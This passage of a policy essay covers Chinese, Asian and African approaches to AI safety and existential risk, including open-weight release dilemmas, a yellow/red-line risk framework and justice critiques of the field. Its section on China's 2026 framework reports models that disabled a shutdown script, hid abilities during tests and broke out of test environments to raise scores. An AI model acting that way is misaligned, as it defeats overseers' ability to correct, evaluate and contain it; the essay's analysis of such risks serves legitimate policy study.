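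Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as biased algorithms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this at the University of Zurich in experiments with about 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms. The result does not fully answer the critics, because newspapers and parliaments can attend to fewer concerns at once than individuals can.

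People who expect to die may also conclude that nothing they do matters. The Observatory's founders saw little panic or passivity in social media responses to earlier articles, but people who have given up are unlikely to post about it. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, an Oxford master's dissertation based on 1,200 Americans, is a better test. Fear and a credible message made people see a greater risk, but showing that regulation could work seemed even more important for winning support for it. This favors campaigns that offer a remedy along with the warning. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, does both. He calls a 10% chance of extinction "somewhat optimistic" if AI development isn't paused, but he expects humanity to survive because people will decide to stop.

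## Safety and development together: China and the rest of Asia

PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory want governments to halt AI development, either now or once it becomes too dangerous. The Chinese government rejects calls to slow down. When American AI leaders renewed such calls in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed one proposal as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). In the same month, a committee guided by the country's internet regulator published guidance on models that deceive their testers and refuse to shut down. Chinese officials see no contradiction between rejecting a slowdown and addressing these risks, because their policy is to advance safety and development together.

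### Equal emphasis

In 2014 Xi Jinping called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's rules on generative AI also commit the state to giving the two equal emphasis. Mandarin generally uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the formula covers AI that escapes human control as well as hacking, forbidden political content and dependence on foreign technology.

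Under the Chinese formula, falling behind is itself a danger, because a country that relies on foreign AI could lose access to it, so a pause could make China less secure. Safety work is also supposed to speed up the use of AI rather than slow progress, since a hospital will more readily adopt a system it trusts. Officials therefore prefer technical standards, testing and regulatory sandboxes to limits on how fast companies may advance. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on a state broadcaster's website, a government researcher praises sandboxes for giving innovators room to make and correct mistakes.

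*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, calls for equal emphasis on development and safety. The same sentence makes innovation the first priority and risk prevention both the starting point and the goal. This wording gives officials no way to decide what to do when the goals conflict, and they could cite it to approve or block almost any model.

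### Publishing a model that can help make a virus

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model that could guide a biology graduate through building a pandemic virus. The company usually publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and alter the model.

The company and the government would both have reasons to publish model weights. Cheung and Wang explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that open weights let developers around the world improve Chinese models, help Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them, and spread Chinese technology in poorer countries. These benefits matter more to a country short of chips. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, although the UN panel's figures for the largest AI supercomputers imply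 about 20%.

Open weights also serve security in the official sense. A ministry that has the weights can run the model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off its access. But the developer could give the ministry the weights privately, so this is not a reason to publish them.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. A developer could train its model to refuse questions about viruses, but TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken the safeguards of open models, and that developers cannot repair every copy. An engineer at the Chinese AI company Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to run the best models on a scale that would threaten China. This is more reassuring about mass cyberattacks than about biological attacks, because a terrorist group might need only a few weeks of answers from one copy on rented machines.

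An official following the formula would try to keep most of the benefits. The company could remove the dangerous biology from the training data, retrain the model and publish that version, or it could offer the full model only as an online service and watch for misuse. Webster thinks Chinese officials might well consider measures such as data filtering sufficient, and not ban open weights even after a biological scare.

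If neither measure worked, the formula of equal emphasis on safety and development would not settle whether the company should publish, because it leaves out whether each choice can be reversed. Someone who follows the precautionary principle would wait, since the company could still publish after a six-month delay but could not undo publication.

Some Chinese scholars have proposed rules on the open release of AI models. Huang Li wants the government to forbid publication of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed three tiers. Companies would register basic models, submit frontier models to security assessments and export controls, and generally keep technology vital to national security closed. Neither proposal is law, and according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance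 Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, academic debate has had little influence on policy.

However, officials and companies became more cautious in 2026. The commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. China also introduced new AI export controls. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* described them as "not the end of open weight".

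The closest real cases concern hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, which was nearly as good at hacking as American models, and admitted that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reported that in December another company, MiniMax, restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and planned to offer them only to selected research institutions in China. The week before, DeepSeek had set stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

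MiniMax's compromise fits the formula well. The company publishes most of the model, but withholds the dangerous part from the public and lets Chinese institutions use it. The compromise will protect people only if outsiders cannot restore the missing abilities with further training.

Chinese officials may also be counting on a warning from abroad. Webster reports that several Chinese experts expect American companies to run into any extraordinary danger first, because the best Chinese open models are about six months behind. In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the gap at only about three months, which would leave less time to react. A warning would also come too late for any model a Chinese company had already published.

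### Who works on extreme risks in China

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, is the closest Chinese equivalent to the nonprofits of Oxford and the Bay Area. It studies Chinese AI policy, tests models and brings Chinese and foreign researchers together. Its founder, Brian Tse, was previously affiliated with Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026.

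Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has closer ties to the state. He sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy, and in 2023 he warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He founded the Center for Long-term AI, a small research group, and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) compare the Beijing institute to a city-level version of a national AI safety institute in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. The Beijing institute appears to test Chinese models.

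Shanghai AI Laboratory is a large, government-backed research center that builds its own models and also studies their dangers. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the official working group on AI safety standards, and the group's vice-chairs come from police and cybersecurity bodies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou can therefore bring the laboratory's ideas directly into official standards, but he needs the agreement of vice-chairs whose main concerns are crime and network security.

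The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network that includes several of these institutions. It debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Its best-known figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and the policy scholar Xue Lan. Both work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where the association has its address. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is closely connected to it.

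CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself, as the British institute does, although several of its members run their own tests. One member, a center under the industry ministry, has little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent the interests of industrial development.

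### Counting papers and drawing lines

Concordia AI regularly surveys Chinese safety work. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous half year, with 11 research groups responsible for a substantial share. That rate would amount to almost 180 papers a year, more than the about 150 publications that Jehn and colleagues found worldwide for 2023. Their search probably missed many of the Chinese papers, since a paper on making a chatbot forget dangerous chemistry may not mention existential risk.

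Concordia also runs a platform that tracks the dangers of frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase could come from changes in method, because Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July.

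In July 2025 Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which describes when developers should restrict or stop a model. For each danger, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. Below the yellow line, a company can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, the company needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses the model. Above the red line, it should suspend development or deployment.

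To assess a danger, testers consider where a company will deploy the model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. For the virus model, these would be a public release of the weights, a malicious biologist and the ability to correct mistakes in laboratory work. The same model could therefore be acceptable inside a secure laboratory but not as a free download.

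The laboratory then examined seven areas of risk. In its first tests, no model crossed a red line:

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | All models below the yellow line |
| AI research without human control | All models below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most below; some reasoning models above |
| Deception and scheming | Most below; some reasoning models above |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most above the yellow line |
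| Biological and chemical weapons | Testers could not rule out that most were above |
| Collusion between AI systems | No overall rating in the summary of results |

The biological result matters most for open weights, because a model above the yellow line needs controlled deployment and a company can't control how others deploy weights it has published. The hacking result is out of date, given what GLM-5.3 and M4 can do.

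The framework takes its guiding idea, the "AI-45° Law", from the laboratory. The law holds that progress should follow the 45-degree line on a graph of capability against safety. This restates the government's formula as a graph and has the same weakness. Capability and safety have no common unit, so the angle depends on the choice of scales. The yellow and red lines are more useful because testers can tell when a model has crossed one.

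### What official texts cover

Chinese officials have written about human control of AI since at least 2021, but mostly in documents that do not bind anyone:

| Official text | Treatment of extreme risks | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, 2021 | AI must always remain under human control | No |
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Safety tests, mainly for politically sensitive output | Yes |
| Governance framework 2.0, 2025 | Weapons knowledge, misuse of open models, loss of control | No |
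| Revised Cybersecurity Law, in force from 2026 | A clause on AI without new duties | Yes |
| Governance framework 3.0, 2026 | Also deception, resistance to shutdown and self-improvement | No |

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) analyze the 2025 framework, which covers nearly thirty risks. The framework's drafters warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and they advised developers to leave such material out of training data. They wanted people to keep the final say over AI systems and suggested circuit breakers for extreme situations. They also warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but proposed little more than better assessment of inherited flaws.

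The 2026 version has more detail on loss of control. TC260 cites reports of a model that disabled a shutdown script and kept working, and of models that hid their abilities during tests. It also cites models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. This probably refers to that summer's break-ins by American models, although TC260 names no company. The committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control, and calls for research on shared norms for catastrophic risks.

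The same list of AI safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. A researcher in Berkeley would not normally count American trade policy as an AI safety problem, but it belongs on the list if *anquan* also means national security.

Other official bodies are less worried. One major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but not AI's possible role in biological weapons. A national standard on responding to AI emergencies barely mentions frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

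### Concern or diplomacy?

One reading is that China talks about extreme risks to gain influence abroad. CnAISDA's record supports this, since it made its debut in Paris and does no testing. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions.

Safety is also part of China's broader campaign for influence. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. China promises to help poorer countries use AI through the organization. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, has argued that countries adopting Chinese open models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them.

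The other reading is that the concern is real. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would certainly be eliminated if it did nothing about AI. His audience included foreigners, so the frameworks, which TC260 released at domestic events, are better evidence. It released the 2025 version at a national cybersecurity week rather than at the UN meetings a week later. Ten days after the release, it began recruiting organizations to draft a formal standard for grading risks. It launched the 2026 version at the same domestic event, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). An official of the internet regulator then told state media that China urgently needed regular testing of models' safeguards, an unlikely admission if the aim were to impress foreigners.

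These readings are compatible because different people have different motives. Yao and Zeng have warned about extinction for years, at home and abroad, and gain little from it. The leadership can support them for diplomatic reasons while its standards bodies prepare in earnest. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that China still gave more weight to development than to safety, in both rhetoric and practice. A binding rule that stopped a profitable release would be much stronger evidence of concern than another framework. The restrictions by MiniMax and DeepSeek in December come closest so far, but those were company decisions.

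China's concern about AI safety could also be sincere but about something different. Sheehan and Singer note that the Communist Party would see an AI system that escapes human control as also escaping the Party's control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that some of what the Chinese state calls safe is fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies. For example, Chinese officials might consider a chatbot that criticizes the Party a safety failure.

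This difference matters a great deal for who controls AI, but little for the problem of models that resist shutdown, since researchers in Beijing and Berkeley both want to be able to shut them down. Even if one party had perfect control of AI, a small group could still use it to seize power, which is the second problem on 80,000 Hours' list.

Chinese scientists' agreement with British and American researchers about extinction is not wholly independent evidence. In 2023 several of them signed the extinction statement issued by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and at Oxford others signed an open letter with Western researchers. Singer and colleagues treat the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a case of ideas spreading from one political system to another, although some Chinese researchers had voiced similar worries in the late 2010s.

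The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow AI development. Both sides need only fear an accident for the channel to work, even if their officials have different philosophies of safety.

### Singapore, Japan and India

Singapore has looked for safety research that rivals can safely share. In April 2025 it hosted researchers from China, the United States and other countries, who agreed on a list of priorities known as the Singapore Consensus. They compared the field to aviation, in which competing manufacturers share safety information because crashes hurt them all. The list covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them in use.

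*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has separate sections on assessing the risk of losing control and on secure testing facilities. It arranges research priorities by policy area, which should make it easier for a ministry to use. But agreeing on research topics does not oblige a company to act on the results. The comparison with aviation also has limits, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so companies may want to keep the method secret.

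AI Safety Asia, a nonprofit, works with officials and researchers in the region, especially in Southeast Asia. Like the Simon Institute's early program in Geneva, it emphasizes training civil servants. Most Southeast Asian governments regulate AI systems that foreign companies build, so they need people who can judge developers' safety claims more than they need their own laboratories.

Japan's government set up an AI safety institute in February 2024, within an agency that promotes information technology. The institute's guide to evaluating AI covers subjects such as misinformation, fairness, privacy and security, but says little about loss of control. In 2025 parliament passed a law that promotes AI research and use and sets no penalties for companies. Japan, like China, has thus combined safety with development, but without China's controls on political content.

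Some independent Japanese researchers are closer to the core's concerns. The AI Alignment Network in Tokyo promotes research on keeping advanced AI in line with human values. Hiroshi Yamakawa, one of its founders, also studies how people could live alongside a superintelligence they no longer controlled. Zeng has similarly written about a future society in which humans and AI adapt to each other. Under Bostrom's definition, a world outside human control might count as an existential catastrophe even if the AI treated people well. Yamakawa's work is a reasonable precaution if control might fail, but it could also make people too willing to give control up.

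India has emphasized access to AI and its practical benefits. Singer and colleagues note that when India announced its safety institute in January 2025, it did not discuss AI that might be hard to control. The summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026 was called the AI Impact Summit and took "people, planet and progress" as its themes. Safe and trusted AI was one of several topics, along with others such as skills and access to computing power. Britain's 2023 summit had focused on the dangers of the most capable models. India has far less influence over those models than the United States or China, but hundreds of millions of its people could benefit from better health care or teaching, so its emphasis is understandable even for a government that takes extinction seriously.

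Asian researchers also work on catastrophic risks other than AI, often without using the core's terms. Nagasaki University's research center for the abolition of nuclear weapons has studied how a nuclear war in Northeast Asia might begin and how many people it could kill. Tianjin University helped write biosecurity guidelines for scientists, published in 2021, with partners including Johns Hopkins University in the United States. The guidelines ask researchers to consider how others could misuse their work and to weigh that danger when deciding whether to publish, a decision the company with the virus model also faces.

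## Unequal vulnerability and the view from Africa

Leaders of small island states have long called climate change an existential threat, meaning a threat to their own nations. Researchers at the core of the field use the word only for threats to humanity as a whole. Anyone judging whether rising seas or advanced AI are existential dangers must first specify whose existence they mean.

### Two definitions and two hard cases

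In *The existential risk space of climate change* (2022), Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues define existential risks as threats to the existence of a person, a community, a nation or humankind. Such a threat has to endanger people's lives or basic needs, such as water, food, health and shelter. A loss of well-being is normally not enough. By this standard, the German floods of 2021 were existential for many people and some small communities, but not for Germany.

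Such a broad definition makes the word "existential" less informative, since almost any deadly flood is existential for somebody. Huggel and colleagues therefore ask analysts to always state the scale.

Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people on low coral islands, is a hard case for both definitions. A treaty that took effect in 2024 lets up to 280 Tuvaluans a year settle in Australia. At that rate, and ignoring births, today's population could move in about 36 years. If everyone settled comfortably in Brisbane before the sea made the islands uninhabitable, nothing existential would have happened by Bostrom's definition, because humanity would keep its potential.

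Huggel and colleagues would probably disagree, but their definition doesn't fit this case well. In this case, Tuvalu has lost its land, but no Tuvaluan lacks food, water or shelter. Huggel and colleagues do allow exceptions for losses of identity, such as when Indigenous people in the Andes said that their community would no longer exist if its glaciers disappeared. Tuvalu would have to count as another exception, which suggests that survival and basic needs are poor measures of whether a nation still exists.

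The colonization of the Americas is a different kind of test because of its death toll. Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte's *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* quotes a figure of 50 million Indigenous people lost. The world had roughly 500 million people in 1500, so this was about a tenth of humanity, the threshold that many researchers use for a global catastrophe. Colonization was not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, since humanity as a whole went on to grow and industrialize.

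For the peoples who disappeared, however, the loss was final. Bostrom's scheme can accurately describe it as a local, terminal danger, but he applied the word "existential" only to global terminal dangers, and the field that grew up around the word was limited to those too.

### The justice critique, step by step

Critics concerned with justice argue that catastrophes do the most harm to people who are already vulnerable. The people who define and rank global risks are a small, homogeneous group, and their values influence which losses they count. The critics conclude that the field's priorities are skewed toward what this group fears.

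Catastrophes strike unequally. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage. The same virus would probably kill a larger share of patients there than in richer regions. A nuclear winter, by contrast, would cause the worst crop losses in the far north, which includes some of the richest countries. Those countries could still outbid poorer ones for any grain on sale.

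The claim that the field is narrow comes partly from insiders. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote the best-known version, *Democratising Risk* (2021), while Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They call the field elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that has decision-making power and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce.

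Almost any body of experts is an elite by that definition, including the UN's climate panel. But governments approve the panel's summaries line by line, and nobody outside existential-risk research has a similar check on that field's rankings. Cremer and Kemp also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men. This is weak evidence, because the survey is old and describes transhumanists rather than risk researchers. The concentration of the field's publications in the United States and Britain is better evidence for their argument.

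Cremer and Kemp's most original argument is about the values behind what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in becoming something more than human. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, however many people it takes. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, people should choose whatever is best for the far future. In a revised version of *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp point out that, under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair living without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be.

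Cremer and Kemp cite one estimate that 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth, and another that 10^58 happy simulated lives are possible if its descendants settle space. Someone who accepts both figures and simply adds up lives will conclude that staying on Earth gives up almost all of those possible lives, so extinction would be only slightly worse. Few people think this way. In a survey of philosophers that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6% were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. But Cremer and Kemp are describing an ideal type, and they acknowledge that many researchers accept only parts of it.

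The choice of values also matters in less exotic cases. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective* cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills 80 million more. Someone who counts only the present generation would care 99 times as much about preventing the first 7.92 billion deaths as about preventing the last 80 million. Parfit thought someone who counts all generations equally should care more about the last 80 million, because their deaths would prevent all later generations from existing.

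A person who counts only the living but expects very powerful AI soon could still put AI and pandemics first, so the critique does not show that all the core's priorities are skewed. It is much stronger on climate change, which 80,000 Hours puts last on its main list. Someone who thinks the loss of a nation is terrible in itself, and not only because of the deaths, would rank climate change higher.

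Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions, use a wider range of methods and let the public judge their policy proposals. They also want to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which futures would be good. Nobody knows how far public judgment would change the ranking. They report that few surveys ask what people think about extinction, and that the answers depend heavily on how researchers frame the questions.

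### Worlds that have already ended

In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) argue that popular writers on extinction are trying to secure "white futures" rather than the future in general. They contrast these writers' books with Black, Indigenous and other futurist traditions, which imagine fairer societies.

One of Mitchell and Chaudhury's examples is the American economist Robin Hanson. In the 2008 book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited, Hanson suggested stocking an underground refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who would know how to live without industry. They would need to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully" until it was time to come out. Mitchell and Chaudhury took this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of color. In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson replied that he meant hiring people with their consent, and asked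 how repopulating the world with people of color could promote whiteness.

Hanson is right to reject the charge of slavery, since nothing in the passage implies force. A milder criticism is that foragers and farmers matter in his plan mainly as the first stage in a return to industry. Boyd and Wilson's work on islands raises a similar problem, because Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands look like poor refuges only if the aim is to rebuild a technological civilization. Someone who thought a farming society could be a good permanent future would find both countries much more valuable.

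Whyte argues that Indigenous peoples have already endured most of what others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, economic ruin and forced relocation. *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* (Whyte, 2019) describes how the United States moved some Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains in the 19th century, about 1,000 miles south, where they had to adapt quickly to a different climate and ecosystem. Whyte adds that for many Indigenous peoples, losing access to an important plant or animal is comparable to its extinction, even if the species survives elsewhere.

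Books on extinction typically describe a stable present and a dreadful future, which makes preserving the present the goal. That goal is doubtful if Whyte's ancestors would have seen today's world as a dystopia. His account also contains evidence about recovery that researchers in the field's British and American core could use. The Potawatomi survived as a people partly because they kept their stories, kinship and forms of government, which rarely appear on lists of what a refuge should store.

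Whyte also explains duties to the future without drawing on longtermism. The Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant, and he suggests that people should decide what to do by imagining how their ancestors and descendants would judge the present. This takes future people's views into account without multiplying their number by a probability, but it gives little help in choosing between two dangers that descendants would equally want to avoid.

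### What the core can answer

Defenders of the core can reply that extinction would harm everyone. It would kill every Tuvaluan and every Potawatomi, and end the traditions that Whyte wants to continue. People who have survived one catastrophe have as much reason as anyone to prevent another that would leave no survivors. This is a good answer to the suggestion that extinction concerns only the powerful, but it does not settle who should decide which risks to take, since the countries that build a dangerous technology usually gain most from it.

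They can also say that a narrow definition need not deny other wrongs, just as a cancer specialist does not belittle heart disease. Critics such as Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods nevertheless accuse the field of treating genocides as less important than extinction, according to The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*. The defenders' reply justifies the definition but works less well for funding, because a donor who funds only existential risks gives nothing to work on dangers outside the definition.

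A narrower term would remove part of the dispute. In *Extinction of the human species*, Ó hÉigeartaigh considers only existential risks that relate to extinction, so his subject does not depend on whether people should settle space. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of definitions by the Oxford philosopher Greaves, discusses whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or lost expected value. Either choice requires a view of which futures are worth having, which is what Cremer and Kemp object to.

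### ILINA and the case for African concern

The ILINA Program in Nairobi finds and trains African researchers to work on global catastrophic risks. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is also a doctoral student at Cambridge and an affiliate of the university's existential-risk center. His research includes traditional African thought about the long-term future, according to LawAI (*Cecil Abungu*). Although ILINA is based in Kenya, it shares much of the framing used by existential-risk researchers in Britain and the United States.

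ILINA's 2024 seminar covered animal welfare as well as AI and biological risks, according to its call for applications. By 2025 its research fellowship was mostly about AI. The program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invited projects on preventing AI-assisted biological attacks and on getting governments in the Global South to worry more about existential risks from AI. The 2026 fellowship offered a choice between governance and technical research.

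Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, make the fullest case for that worry. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable tasks. They argue that such systems would do particular harm in countries with weak institutions, frequent armed conflict and economies that depend on cheap labor:

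| Danger | Why the Global South is exposed |
|---|---|
| Economic decline | Rich countries could automate work they now send abroad, such as telemarketing |
| Deadlier wars | Many countries already have recurring conflicts |
| Lasting dictatorship | Corrupt courts may not stop AI surveillance |
| Manipulation | People trust technology more and have had less schooling |
| Cultural subordination | Developers train models mostly on Western data and judgments |
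| Mass death or extinction | AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with human survival |

The last danger differs from the others because an AI system that killed everyone would not spare rich countries. Abungu and colleagues reply that deaths in the Global South would still be especially unjust if the technology came from the North and mainly benefited people there. They add that extinction would violate many communities' traditions of caring for future generations. These are reasons to object to the risk, but they do not show that poor countries are more exposed to it. That claim is strongest for job losses, wars and dictatorship.

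Abungu and colleagues doubt that national rules would protect people, because users can get around a ban on foreign software and few regulators have the staff to enforce one. They therefore recommend that governments act while companies are still developing AI. They want governments to appoint expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, and to form coalitions to press the companies and their home countries.

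### When is a disaster severe?

In February 2026 Ireri and colleagues, most of them at ILINA or the University of Cape Town, turned this concern into a plan for testing AI. Leading companies define severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The researchers keep the death toll but would count any economic loss above 5% of a country's annual output. Using their figures for each economy, the difference is large:

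| Country | Annual output | 5% of output | A $200 billion loss as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 6% |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 154% |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | more than 24,000% |

Britain could cover most of a $200 billion loss from its reserves and borrow the rest. The researchers write that the same loss would be an "existential crisis" for Kenya, using "existential" in Huggel's sense rather than Bostrom's. The comparison shows that a company using a fixed dollar threshold could overlook a disaster that ruined an African country, though it does not show that AI could do $200 billion of damage in Kenya, which has much less property to lose.

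A purely relative threshold would cause the opposite problem in the largest economies. Five percent of American output is about $1.5 trillion, so a cyberattack that cost the United States half a trillion dollars would not count. Companies could avoid this by using whichever threshold is lower.

The researchers also count only harm that is sudden and would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. This keeps attention on cases where changing the AI would help most, but it could exclude some of the most likely African disasters. If someone used AI to spread ethnic hatred before a massacre, investigators might never be able to show that the massacre would otherwise have been smaller.

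On loss of control, their conclusion is close to that of researchers in Britain and the United States. They find no cause specific to Africa that would lead an AI system to acquire the wrong goals, because developers everywhere use the same training methods and similar designs. But unfamiliar languages and conditions may expose faults that tests elsewhere miss. A company in California therefore has a selfish reason to pay for tests in Africa, since a fault discovered in Lagos could also cause harm in London.

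The researchers draw a comparison with the global campaign against malaria that began in 1955, which applied much the same eradication plan everywhere and failed in Africa partly because health systems there were too weak. Their example of the present danger is a $50 million project, announced in January 2026, in which OpenAI and the Gates Foundation plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

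Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* advises African governments to require safety tests and fund local laboratories, and asks companies to provide computing power and access to their models. The cost of using models may be a smaller obstacle than the paper suggests. It estimates that a project using 50 million tokens (pieces of text) could cost $6,000 a month, but at its price of $10 per million tokens, the cost would be $500. Equipment to run the largest open models is a bigger problem, at $40,000 or more. So is electricity, since the paper reports that sub-Saharan countries average 87 blackouts a year.

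### Cape Town and Nigeria

Three of the same researchers had already helped write a broader agenda, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), which begins with dangers such as election interference and lost jobs and proposes an African AI safety institute. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) cites one reason for this proposal, that only 26.8% of the states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

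The University of Cape Town hosts the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which is not a full institute but has similar aims. Its targets are modest: according to the university's *Impact & Outcomes*, it wants to train at least 20 researchers, produce at least six publications and influence policy in at least two African countries.

Cape Town also hosted a 2026 fellowship on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with each other and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes one project that tested whether AI agents could represent people faithfully in a group discussion, and another that tested whether agents shared private information at appropriate times. Researchers in Berkeley could have done either project, so the fellowship was more useful for bringing Africans into the field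 than for changing the questions it studies.

AI Safety Hub Nigeria has a similar purpose and includes biosecurity in its program. The founder of another Nigerian group wrote in *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* that the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands". Yet Segun and colleagues' paper alone has 25 authors, most of them at African institutions. The founder's count is plausible only if it is limited to people who work mainly on the most advanced AI.

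### Pandemics and food shocks

Much African work on catastrophes is unconnected to AI or the core. Ireri and colleagues report that the continent has more than 160 public health emergencies a year, most of them outbreaks of infectious disease. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, an African Union agency, coordinates the response. In August 2024 it declared mpox a continental emergency, one day before the World Health Organization declared an international one.

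In November 2021, laboratories in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus and quickly told the world. Within days, Britain, the EU and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa. Everyone gained from the warning, but the countries that gave it lost visitors and trade. A fund to compensate such countries would make early warnings more likely in a worse pandemic.

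The African Union set up African Risk Capacity in 2012 to insure governments against drought. It estimates crop losses from satellite data and pays out quickly, so that governments can buy food before people sell their animals and tools. During Malawi's severe drought of 2016, its model at first showed that no payment was due, because the model was based on a slower-growing maize than many farmers had planted. African Risk Capacity corrected the error and paid about $8 million, but months late. Ireri and colleagues fear the same kind of mistaken assumption in AI tests designed elsewhere.

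Such insurance works because drought rarely strikes every member at once. A nuclear winter would affect all of them, and payouts would be of little use if no one was selling grain. The food reserves and trade agreements that ALLFED recommends would do more for countries that depend on imports.

### A distraction or a danger?

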